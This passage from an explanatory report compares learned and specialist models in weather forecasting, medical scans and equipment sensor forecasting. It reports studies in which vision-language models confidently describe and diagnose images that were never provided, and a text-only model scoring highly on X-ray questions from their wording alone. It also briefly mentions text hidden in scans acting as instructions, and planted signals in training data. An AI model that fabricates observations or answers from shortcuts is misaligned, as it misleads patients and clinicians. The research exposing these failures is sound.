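| Reduction in CRPS, three days ahead | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in predicting whether a heat record would fall, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

A heat record here means a temperature above anything in ERA5 for that place, month and time of day between 1979 and 2017. The learned models were well calibrated for records, while the physics-based ensemble predicted too few. On 19 July 2022, for example, London was hotter than every forecast the ensemble had made three and a half days earlier. Statistically correcting the physics-based ensemble removed much of its disadvantage, so part of the learned models' lead comes from fixing systematic errors that simple statistics can also fix.

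### Storms missing from the training data

A temperature that would break London's July record is ordinary in Seville, so a model whose training data includes Seville's weather may not need any physical law to predict it in London. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained five versions of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every example containing a hurricane or typhoon of Category 3 or above anywhere in the world. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

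The version trained without any strong storms could not forecast them accurately. The same physics governs weak and strong storms, so a model that had learned it should have done better. All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so the usual scores would have hidden this failure. For other versions, strong storms were removed from the training data in just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. Their results were more encouraging and suggested that the model could learn from strong storms in one region and forecast them in another.

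FourCastNet is older than Google's model. But the newer models' success with heat records doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' result, because those models had decades of strong storms and heatwaves to learn from.

### Records and peak winds

In April 2026 Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than learned models. Wessel and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair because it mostly used learned models that give a single forecast. Training on squared error makes these models predict the average of the possible outcomes, as with the blurred pixels discussed earlier. If there is an 80% chance of 36°C and a 20% chance of 41°C, such a model predicts 37°C, so it never forecasts that a 40°C record will be broken. HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast, describes one possible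 outcome and will sometimes predict 41°C.

Scoring models only on days when a record was broken also favours exaggeration, since a forecaster who predicted a record every day would score well. These points explain why the learned models predicted too few records, but they don't fully explain HRES's smaller errors, so HRES must have had some other advantage. On the days that reach 41°C in this example, the average forecast has a squared error of 16, while a random pick between 36°C and 41°C has an expected squared error of 20.

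The choice of reference data is one possible explanation. *Beyond the record* (2026) repeats the comparison for 2020 with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. On heat and cold records, all three had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, but HRES had the smallest errors when measured against the data ECMWF uses to start HRES.

For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a score that first corrects each model's systematic errors, and by that measure Pangu-Weather generally did better than HRES for record winds more than a day ahead. The learned forecasts probably contain useful information about when and where the wind will be extreme, but give speeds that are too low.

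Chalumeau and colleagues found the same pattern in tropical cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025, the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted the storm's location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately but underestimated their strength, which the ensemble predicted better.

The learned model also reproduced the link between wind and pressure in real cyclones, where stronger winds go with lower pressure at the centre. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 in the model's forecasts and −0.88 in ECMWF's reference data. Training scored each variable separately and did not explicitly reward this link, but a model can learn that two quantities move together without learning why.

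The weak winds may come from the training data, ERA5, which underestimates peak winds in cyclones. The learned model's wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on data with stronger winds. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect ERA5 but warn that this resemblance doesn't prove it is the cause. If they are right, the model learned its training data accurately, including the underestimated winds.

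## Medical scans: specialist models against general ones

Learned weather models probably underestimate cyclone winds because their training data does. A model trained on medical scans can also copy faults from its data, because it learns from scans from particular hospitals and from what the doctors there wrote about them. Medicine has unusually good evidence on whether specialist models help in practice, including a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women. Researchers have also begun to test general vision-language models against radiologists on the same scans.

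### From pixels to a diagnosis

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays. The network has about 7 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, but its steps from pixels to diagnosis are still typical.

They shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels. The network slides small filters over the picture, and each filter responds to a simple pattern such as an edge. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, until the X-ray has become a representation $h$ of just 15 numbers. A weighted sum of those numbers gives the probability of pneumonia:

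$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts all the weights, including those in the filters, to reduce the loss

$$L_{\text{scan}}=-\,y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the X-ray's label is "pneumonia" and 0 if it is not. This is the language model's loss applied to a choice between two answers. The filters didn't start from scratch, because the network had already learned to classify everyday photographs.

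Even this specialist model learned partly from text, because its labels came from the reports radiologists had written on each X-ray. At two of the three hospital systems in the study, software turned the reports into labels. For Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a simple text classifier to label the rest. If a radiologist missed a case of pneumonia, the network trained on that X-ray as a negative example. The Mount Sinai labels were also looser than the others, since they counted an X-ray as positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

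Foundation models are trained on a much larger collection of scans instead of everyday photographs. Pathology models learn from millions to billions of microscope images of tissue, according to *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024). This training usually needs no diagnoses. Developers can then train a small classifier on the model's representation using relatively few labelled slides, much as astronomers do with AION-1.

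### How a pneumonia model used the hospital

Zech and colleagues used X-rays from Mount Sinai, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in one collection than in the others.

| Source | X-rays | Labelled "pneumonia" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| NIH | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

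The models were evaluated by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose we combine the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays and use a rule that ignores the lungs completely. It gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a score of 0.342 and every NIH X-ray a score of 0.012. Of the X-rays with pneumonia, 91.5% come from Mount Sinai. Of those without it, 79.9% come from NIH. The rule ranks a pair correctly when the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and it ties when both come from the same place:

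$$\text{AUC}=0.915\times0.799+\tfrac12\,(0.915\times0.201+0.085\times0.799)\approx0.86$$

This rule uses no information about anyone's lungs, yet it had an AUC of 0.861 on Zech and colleagues' test X-rays, which is high enough to make it look like a useful diagnostic test.

A network can follow nearly the same rule if it can work out where an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it correctly identified the source of all but 12 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and all but 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but the network didn't need it, because most regions of an NIH image were enough alone to identify the source.

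The pneumonia network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on the combined test set, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone. Information about which hospital an X-ray came from helps only when the test mixes hospitals, which is probably why the combined score was higher than either separate one. The network scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training data, but that figure is uncertain because it is based on only 39 cases of pneumonia.

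To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues then built five training collections, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every collection, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how unevenly the cases were divided between the two sources. The second column below shows the result of the calculation above for each collection.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network, same two sources | Network, Indiana |
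|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on the balanced collection scored worst at the hospitals that supplied its training data and best in Indiana. A developer who tested only at those hospitals would have chosen a network that did worse in Indiana.

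Balancing therefore works only against a shortcut that somebody has noticed. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored one set of images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they went back and looked at the images. A hospital that trains a model only for its own use could still end up with such a shortcut.

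Testing at another hospital won't catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network trained to detect collapsed lungs may learn to detect the tubes. Since hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the network could do well in every external test and still miss newly arrived patients who don't have one yet.

### COVID-19 and the hospital's dye

The same problem returned during the pandemic. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues reported that X-ray models for COVID-19 relied on shortcuts and did worse at new hospitals. Some training data made shortcuts hard to avoid. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis of COVID-19* notes that most earlier papers took their X-rays of people without COVID-19 from a collection of children aged one to five. If the COVID-19 patients are adults, a network can classify nearly every X-ray correctly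 by distinguishing adults from young children.

Pathology foundation models, which are trained on far more images than those small, hastily developed models, have improved but still have the same problem. Laboratories stain tissue with dyes before scanning it, and the shade depends on the laboratory's procedure. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models and found that their representations revealed the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that a classifier could identify the centre with 93–99% accuracy for all but one of the models.

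This matters for diagnosis because a classifier tends to give similar answers for images with similar representations. De Jong and colleagues traced classification errors and found that the classifiers confused images of different cancers from the same centre. Their robustness index compares how strongly biology and medical centre influence which images have similar representations, and a value above 1 means that biology has more influence. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, and only slightly.

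Kömen and colleagues later examined 20 models and tried two remedies together. Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of the slides so that they look as if they came from one laboratory. Batch correction then adjusts the models' representations to remove remaining differences between centres. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, the models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, none was fully robust, and accuracy still fell between centres with both remedies. Models trained on more data were generally more robust (a correlation of 0.69).

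The newest remedy is to fine-tune the models themselves. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) does this to ten models, including Virchow2, and measures robustness on images from 34 medical centres. But current models are still sensitive to which medical centre an image comes from. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models by robustness on three sets of images and got nearly the same order each time, which suggests that this sensitivity is a stable property of a model rather than an accident of one dataset.

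Pathology models learn directly from measurements of tissue, the kind of training data that critics of text training ask for. Their representations still partly encode which dye and scanner were used. These signals arose without tampering, but an attacker could plant similar ones by altering the training scans.

### The MASAI trial

Shortcuts like these make it unwise to trust a scan model just because it scores well on a test. It is more useful to ask whether patients benefit when doctors use the model. MASAI, a large Swedish trial, partly answers that question for breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

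The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two equal groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, a specialist program (Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical) sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas, and most were read by only one radiologist.

*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do, according to an early analysis, and detected 29% more cancers, according to another. Using one reader instead of two for 88% of the mammograms would reduce reading by about that much. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections didn't come from raising more false alarms.

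Some breast cancers grow too slowly to cause harm, so finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. The final analysis therefore focused on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

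Gommers and colleagues designed MASAI to test whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning no worse than standard screening by more than a set margin, and the trial found that it was. Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI reduced interval cancers by 12% in landmark trial* makes a stronger claim, crediting the software with the lower rate of interval cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance. The reported 27% fall in aggressive interval cancers involves even smaller numbers.

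Even the weaker claim is valuable, since it means Swedish radiologists could read far fewer mammograms without missing noticeably more cancers. MASAI is better evidence than any benchmark score in this field because it compared outcomes for real, randomly assigned patients. But it tested a specialist program working with radiologists in one country, so it doesn't show how well the program would do alone or with another country's machines.

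### General models take Radiology's Last Exam

The evidence on general models comes mostly from tests with selected cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 difficult CT, MRI and X-ray cases. Each had one definite diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image without laboratory results. Readers had to name the most specific diagnosis they could and got 1 point for an exact match, half a point for a partly correct answer and nothing for a wrong one.

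| Reader | Score on the same 50 cases |
|---|---|
| Four qualified radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, through its programming interface | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, through its website | 51% |
| Four radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The two results for Gemini 3.0 Pro come from a follow-up in November 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The best score by a general model had nearly doubled in about three months. In one case, an inflamed appendix, GPT-5 went back and forth between several bowel conditions and chose the wrong one, while Gemini 3.0 Pro located the appendix and gave the correct diagnosis.

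The claim in the follow-up's title is less certain than it looks. Datta and colleagues break down the original results by type of scan and report trainee scores of 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which can't average to 45%. If those scores are right, the trainees scored about 56% overall, roughly level with Gemini 3.0 Pro. The qualified radiologists are well ahead on either set of figures.

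The same laboratory has since released RadLE 2.0, with 200 cases and 16 models. Readers state how confident they are on a scale from 0 to 4, and they can answer "I don't know". As The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains, a correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is 2,000, or 10 points per case. A reader who answers everything with full confidence and gets a share $p$ right therefore scores

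$$2000\,p-2000\,(1-p)=2000\,(2p-1)$$

which is zero for someone who is right half the time and 800 for someone who is right 70% of the time.

The radiologists scored 988.7. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro gave more correct diagnoses than any other model, nearly as many as the radiologists, but its main score was lower than Claude Fable 5's. The top general models are therefore almost as accurate as the radiologists on these cases, and much of the remaining gap is in calibration. Several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at identifying cases it should leave to a person.

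Models trained specially for medicine did not do well. Like the other open models, they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. With galaxies, by contrast, the specialist Zoobot easily beat Qwen. The results may differ because RadLE covers many organs and types of scan and includes unusual diseases, while Zoobot answered a fixed set of questions about one kind of object. The general models are also much larger than most of the specialised ones, so training on medical data isn't the only difference between them.

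RadLE, too, differs from a radiologist's everyday work. Its developers deliberately chose hard cases, so a model that scores 57% on them may do much better on ordinary ones. The first version also required each model to give a one-line diagnosis without expressing any doubt, whereas a radiologist can ask for another scan.

### Answering without the image

A model that answers questions about scans correctly may not have used the scans. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking models about images without providing the images.

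Researchers wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture is visible in "this" X-ray, and gave them to models without attaching the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image without expressing any doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included an ordinary instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most of them. For example, GPT-5 reported clear lungs on a missing X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro reported a stroke on a missing brain scan.

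Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of missing medical image. Its answers leaned towards disease, and heart attacks and skin cancer were among the common diagnoses. The prompts falsely stated that there was one attachment, which made the model more likely to answer as if it had an image. But a failed upload in hospital software could produce a very similar prompt, and a patient might then get a diagnosis of melanoma from an empty file. Such software would use programming interfaces, through which models detected missing images less often than in their ordinary apps.

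#### Passing the test from its wording

A model that can invent an image can also use the invention to answer an exam question. If a question describes a 70-year-old smoker who has lost weight and asks what the mass in his lung is most likely to be, a medical student could choose "lung cancer" without looking at the X-ray. There may also be less obvious clues, such as wrong options that are less detailed than the right one, or question-generating software that favours certain answers.

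Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could do with such clues alone. They took a small text-only model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA dataset, with every image removed. On ReXVQA's held-out test it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison was unfair to the radiologists, who had not studied 100,000 earlier questions from the same source. But a test on which a model can get the top score without seeing the X-rays is a poor measure of skill at reading them. As with the hospital shortcut, the model relied on an irrelevant clue, in this case the wording of the question rather than the metal token.

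The control is simple. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes it as a comparison between two answers from a model $M$ to the same question $q$:

$$r^{\text{img}}=M(x,q),\qquad r^{\emptyset}=M(\emptyset,q)$$

where $x$ is the image and $\emptyset$ means that there is none. If a model does about as well without images as with them, its score is not evidence that it can interpret them. The control works on a whole test better than on a single answer, because a model can give the same answer twice for different reasons.

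When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it usually did worse than when they left out the image without telling it. Many benchmark developers use the guessing prompt to weed out questions that don't need the image, so they have probably kept too many of those questions.

#### How much of the score comes from text

Asadi and colleagues report that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when tested on six benchmarks without the images. They calculate this "mirage score" by dividing accuracy without images by accuracy with them. The score somewhat exaggerates the problem because it doesn't correct for lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that got 75% right with the images and guessed at random without them would still have a mirage score of 67%, because random guessing gets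 50% right.

Their detailed counts also show more variation than the average suggests. These are the results on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 difficult medical questions with five options each:

| Model | With images | Without images | Cleaned test, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |

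Even without images, all three scored far above the 20% expected from guessing. But Gemini 3 Pro gained 39.9 points from the images, slightly more than its score without them. This conflicts with the paper's claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. The counts may come from a separate run. In any case, the most accurate of the three also depended most on the images.

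The last column comes from a procedure called B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the models answered correctly without the image. This left 514 of the 2,000 questions. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, 240 of 1,042 questions remained, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

Lucky guesses account for part of these falls. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on $1-0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions, so B-Clean would remove nearly half of even a perfect test. The remaining questions are also harder than average, because their wording led all three models to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean only for comparing models, and they don't claim that the models never use images.

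Mercor, a company that sells evaluation data, wrote 200 new questions in the style of MedXpertQA-MM. Three more recent models all scored lower on these than on the original public questions: GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 79.5% to 64.7%, Claude Opus 5 from 79.8% to 64.1%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 83.5% to 62.7%. Gemini 3.7 Flash went from the highest score of the three to the lowest. The public questions may have been in the models' training data, or the new questions may be harder.

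#### Why training allows it

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains why a model might learn to ignore images. Consider the best model that uses only the question $Q$ and the best one that also uses the image $V$. The difference between their losses equals the information that the image adds about the answer $A$:

$$L_{\text{question only}}-L_{\text{question and image}}=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

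A model that ignores the image can't get its average loss below 0.69 on a type of question where half the answers are "yes", but it can reach 0.06 where 99% are. In the second case, learning to interpret the image would reduce the loss very little. More training data of the same kind won't help, because it has the same pattern. The language part of the model has also had far more training than the image part when the two are joined, so the model learns the verbal clues first.

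Across the ten subject areas in that paper, at least one of five models answered 46.1% of questions correctly without the image. The image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the subject area, so some tests do require a model to use the image. A benchmark's developers can check whether theirs does by also testing models without the image.

Testing a model without the scan can also serve as a safeguard during use. Asadi's group built a system for heart scans that compares each component's answer with the one it gives when the scan is missing. The group reports that the system never described a missing scan and was as accurate as before, although the individual models inside it still described scans that weren't there.

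### Joining a scan encoder to a language model

Developers have also tried to combine the strengths of the two kinds of model. Google's MedGemma, introduced in *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), joins MedSigLIP, an image encoder with 400 million weights, to a language model. The smaller MedGemma model has about 4 billion weights and accepts both images and text. The larger one has 27 billion and comes in a text-only version and a version that also accepts images.

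The MedSigLIP encoder turns a scan into a set of vectors, which the language model processes together with the tokens of the question. The encoder determines what information about the scan reaches the language model. The language model interprets the question and writes the answer, using medical knowledge learned from text. It can also take into account a patient's history, which Zech's network could not take as input. One disadvantage is that text hidden in a scan could now act as an instruction.

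The encoder has also learned from text. MedSigLIP is based on SigLIP, which trains an encoder by matching images to their captions, much as AstroCLIP matches galaxy images to spectra. This teaches the encoder to keep the features that captions mention. The encoder may discard a shadow that doctors seldom describe, and the language model then cannot recover it, however much medical knowledge it has.

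The encoder may also preserve the shadow while the language model ignores it and answers from the wording of the question. Researchers can distinguish the two failures by freezing the encoder and training a small classifier on its output, as astronomers do with galaxy models. If the classifier detects the disease and the full model doesn't, the problem is in the language model's use of that output. MedGemma's developers report strong results on questions about medical images, but Google's evaluations have included VQA-RAD, one of the benchmarks on which Asadi and colleagues found that models did well without images. Those scores would be more informative alongside the model's scores on the same questions without images.

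The strongest claim for a specialised model of this kind comes from Harrison.ai, which sells one. *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model* (2026) describes a system trained on 6 million diagnostic studies and 18 million written conversations about them. On a short-case exam that British radiologists have to pass, its median score was 86.5, above the average pass mark of 73.2. The company says that none of the other models it tested passed, including Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.

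This doesn't contradict RadLE 2.0, since a well-funded specialist may do better than the open medical models that performed badly there. But Harrison.Rad 1.5's results were less impressive on an older exam of quick judgements, where it passed 24.3% of the complete papers. General models have also improved quickly since GPT-5. Harrison.ai chose the exams and ran the comparison itself, so a test on RadLE's private cases, which neither side has trained on, would be more convincing.

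## Equipment sensor data: forecasting, fault detection and maintenance

Factories, power stations and airlines put sensors on their equipment so they can repair it before it breaks down. An accelerometer on a pump records vibration thousands of times a second, because a cracked bearing may cause only a faint, rapid knocking. Temperature and pressure change more slowly, so one reading a minute is often enough. Electric current can also reveal wear, because a motor draws more current when a worn part makes it work harder.

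Engineers use these readings for three main tasks. Forecasting means predicting future readings, such as the oil temperature in an electrical transformer the next afternoon. Fault detection means deciding whether a machine is behaving abnormally and, preferably, which part is causing the problem. Estimating remaining life means predicting how many more hours or flights a part will last.

Forecasts can help detect faults, because a reading far outside the predicted range suggests that something has changed. But if a bearing wears out over a year, its readings may stay within the range every day, since each forecast is based on readings that are already slightly worse. A model that forecasts well may therefore still miss faults. Researchers have mostly compared language models with sensor models on forecasting, so their results may not show which are better at detecting faults.

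### Why raw vibration makes poor text

Suppose an accelerometer takes 12,000 readings a second, and a language model receives each one as five tokens: a sign, three digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. One second of vibration would take up 60,000 tokens. Rounding the readings to whole numbers of up to three digits might cut this to two tokens per reading, one for the number and one for the comma, but that is still 24,000 tokens a second.

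Models built for time series, which are sequences of readings over time, need much less computation to process the same signal. Google's TimesFM-3 groups 32 readings into each token (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026, *Foundation or Formula?*), so one second of the signal takes only 375 tokens. A standard transformer compares tokens in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. The language model uses 160 times as many tokens, so it has to compare about 25,600 times as many pairs.

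*STRIDE* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) points out that text tokenisers also break numbers into fragments. A language model has to learn that 0.99 is close to 1.01 even though the digits differ, much as the orbit model had to learn which of its 7,000 bins were neighbours.

Time-series models can also take in only a short stretch of vibration data. Amazon's Chronos-2 accepts up to 8,192 past readings and TimesFM-3 up to 15,360, or about 0.7 and 1.3 seconds at this sampling rate. Engineers therefore usually reduce the signal to a few summary values, such as its overall strength and its strength at certain frequencies. Ten such values an hour make 1,680 numbers a week, or about 8,400 tokens, which a current language model can easily take in. The number of tokens is therefore a reason not to give a language model raw vibration data as text, but it doesn't rule out summaries or slower readings.

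### Taking the language model out

Some researchers tried to avoid the token problem by feeding readings directly into a language model's inner layers. A small added network turns each group of readings into a vector of the size the language model expects, and another turns the language model's output into a forecast. The researchers hoped that a model trained to predict sequences of words would also be good at predicting sequences of readings.

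Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested this by removing the language model from three popular systems. They made three versions of each system, replacing the language model with nothing, a single attention layer (the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another), or a single small transformer block. They trained all the versions and compared them on 13 datasets, several from electrical transformers, using two measures of error.

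| System | Language model inside | Comparisons won by a version without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | LLaMA | 26 of 26 |
| CALF | GPT-2 | 22 of 26 |
| OneFitsAll | GPT-2 | 19 of 26 |

These counts make the language models look worse than they are, because each original system was compared with three replacements. If all four versions were equally good, one of the replacements would do best about three-quarters of the time, or in 19.5 of 26 comparisons. OneFitsAll's result is what we would expect if its language model made no difference. Only Time-LLM's result strongly suggests that the language model made its forecasts worse, and the difference was often small. On one set of hourly readings from an electrical transformer, removing the language model lowered the average error from 0.432 to 0.419.

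Tan and colleagues also shuffled the systems' input readings, and the forecasts hardly changed. A model that had carried over a skill with sequences should have forecast less accurately after the shuffling. The simpler versions cut training and running time by up to a factor of a thousand.

The main reply is that these tests were too small. Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, trained GPT-2-based forecasters jointly on 55 datasets and tested them on seven others. They tried two methods of connecting readings to the language model. The version containing the pretrained language model had the lowest error on six of the seven new datasets with one method and on five with the other. Its advantage was less consistent on datasets used in training, where it had the lowest error on six or seven of ten, depending on the method.

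Some of their other evidence is weaker than it looks. In one set-up, pretrained weights beat random weights on all 17 datasets, but the researchers had frozen the language model during training. A frozen network with random weights scrambles its input, and training can't change its weights to fix this. Removing the network also gave better results than using random weights on all 17 datasets. It is fairer to compare the pretrained model with no language model, and that comparison suggests that training on text can help a forecaster with unfamiliar data.

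It is unclear whether better language models would help more. *Fusing Large Language Models with Temporal Transformers for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that replacing GPT-2 with newer and larger Llama and Qwen models made forecasts worse. The August 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes the evidence as mixed. It also warns that researchers who change the preprocessing or tuning when they remove the language model are testing a different system.

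### How Chronos-2 learns from numbers

Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) is a forecasting model with 120 million weights, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. It puts every series on a common scale, cuts it into patches and turns each patch into a vector. Its layers then alternate between combining information from different times within a series and combining information from related series at the same point in time. This lets a forecast of a pump's temperature draw on the pump's electric current, or on next week's planned load if the operator supplies it.

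Instead of a single value, Chronos-2 predicts a set of quantiles, which are values that the reading should stay below with a given probability $\tau$. Training reduces a loss of the form

$$L_\tau(y,q)=\max\{\tau(y-q),\ (1-\tau)(q-y)\}$$

where $q$ is the prediction and $y$ is the actual reading. Suppose the model puts a bearing's 90% quantile at 80°C. If the bearing reaches 85°C, the loss is $0.9\times5=4.5$, but if it reaches only 75°C, the loss is $0.1\times5=0.5$. The model does best by choosing a temperature that the bearing exceeds one time in ten. An engineer can use such a value as an alarm threshold, provided that the model is well calibrated for that machine.

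Chronos-2's training data are not closely tied to real machines. Ansari and colleagues had few real collections of related series, so they used artificial ones to teach the model how series can be related. Their software generated single series with trends, cycles and noise, then combined them using random formulas, some of which made one series follow another after a delay. TimesFM-3's training data include Wikipedia page views and Google searches, along with artificial series. Both models have learned a lot about how numbers tend to change over time, but neither is a domain model for pumps or turbines, so they are only a loose test of Ho's argument for scientific measurements.

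In a test on German rivers, a model with general knowledge of this kind still predicted much better after training on the rivers' own measurements. Ansari and colleagues had Chronos-2 predict the flow of 1,582 rivers from rainfall and other weather data, and scored its predictions on a measure calculated like $R^2$. Without any training on rivers, it had a median score of 0.68, compared with 0.15 when it couldn't use the weather data. Specialist networks trained on those rivers scored 0.90, and Chronos-2 matched them after fine-tuning on the same data.

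### Simple statistics are hard to beat

On *fev-bench*, a set of 100 forecasting tasks, Ansari and colleagues found that Chronos-2 beat every statistical method they tried, as well as networks trained separately for each task. Jain and Sen (2026) claim in *TimesFM-3* that Google's newer model clearly outperforms other forecasters. In both cases, the developers tested their own models. Many public test datasets have also appeared in models' training data. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a review of 401 datasets used to test 22 time-series models, in which only about 6% of the datasets had never been in any of the models' training data.

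Ebrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by generating 7,200 new series from nine known formulas. They compared TimesFM-3 with automatic versions of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, two classical methods that fit a simple equation to past values. Neither approach was best overall. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in every scenario, whereas every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best in at least one scenario. But the worst classical failures occurred when the data covered only two seasonal cycles. With at least four cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on data that followed a seasonal ARIMA formula.

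TimesFM-3 was no better than simple benchmarks at predicting demand that is zero in most periods, as demand for spare parts often is. The researchers also tested three time-series models on a quantity that rises and then levels off, like the temperature of a machine warming up. In forecasts 25 to 48 steps ahead, all three wrongly predicted a decline. TimesFM-3 is therefore a safe first choice for a short forecast with little history, but a company with years of readings from one machine should also try ARIMA, which needs almost no computing power.

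Results on real data are also mixed. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which time-series models did no better than carefully tuned networks trained for one task. On irregular series, the time-series models did worse than statistical methods.

### Two tests with opposite winners

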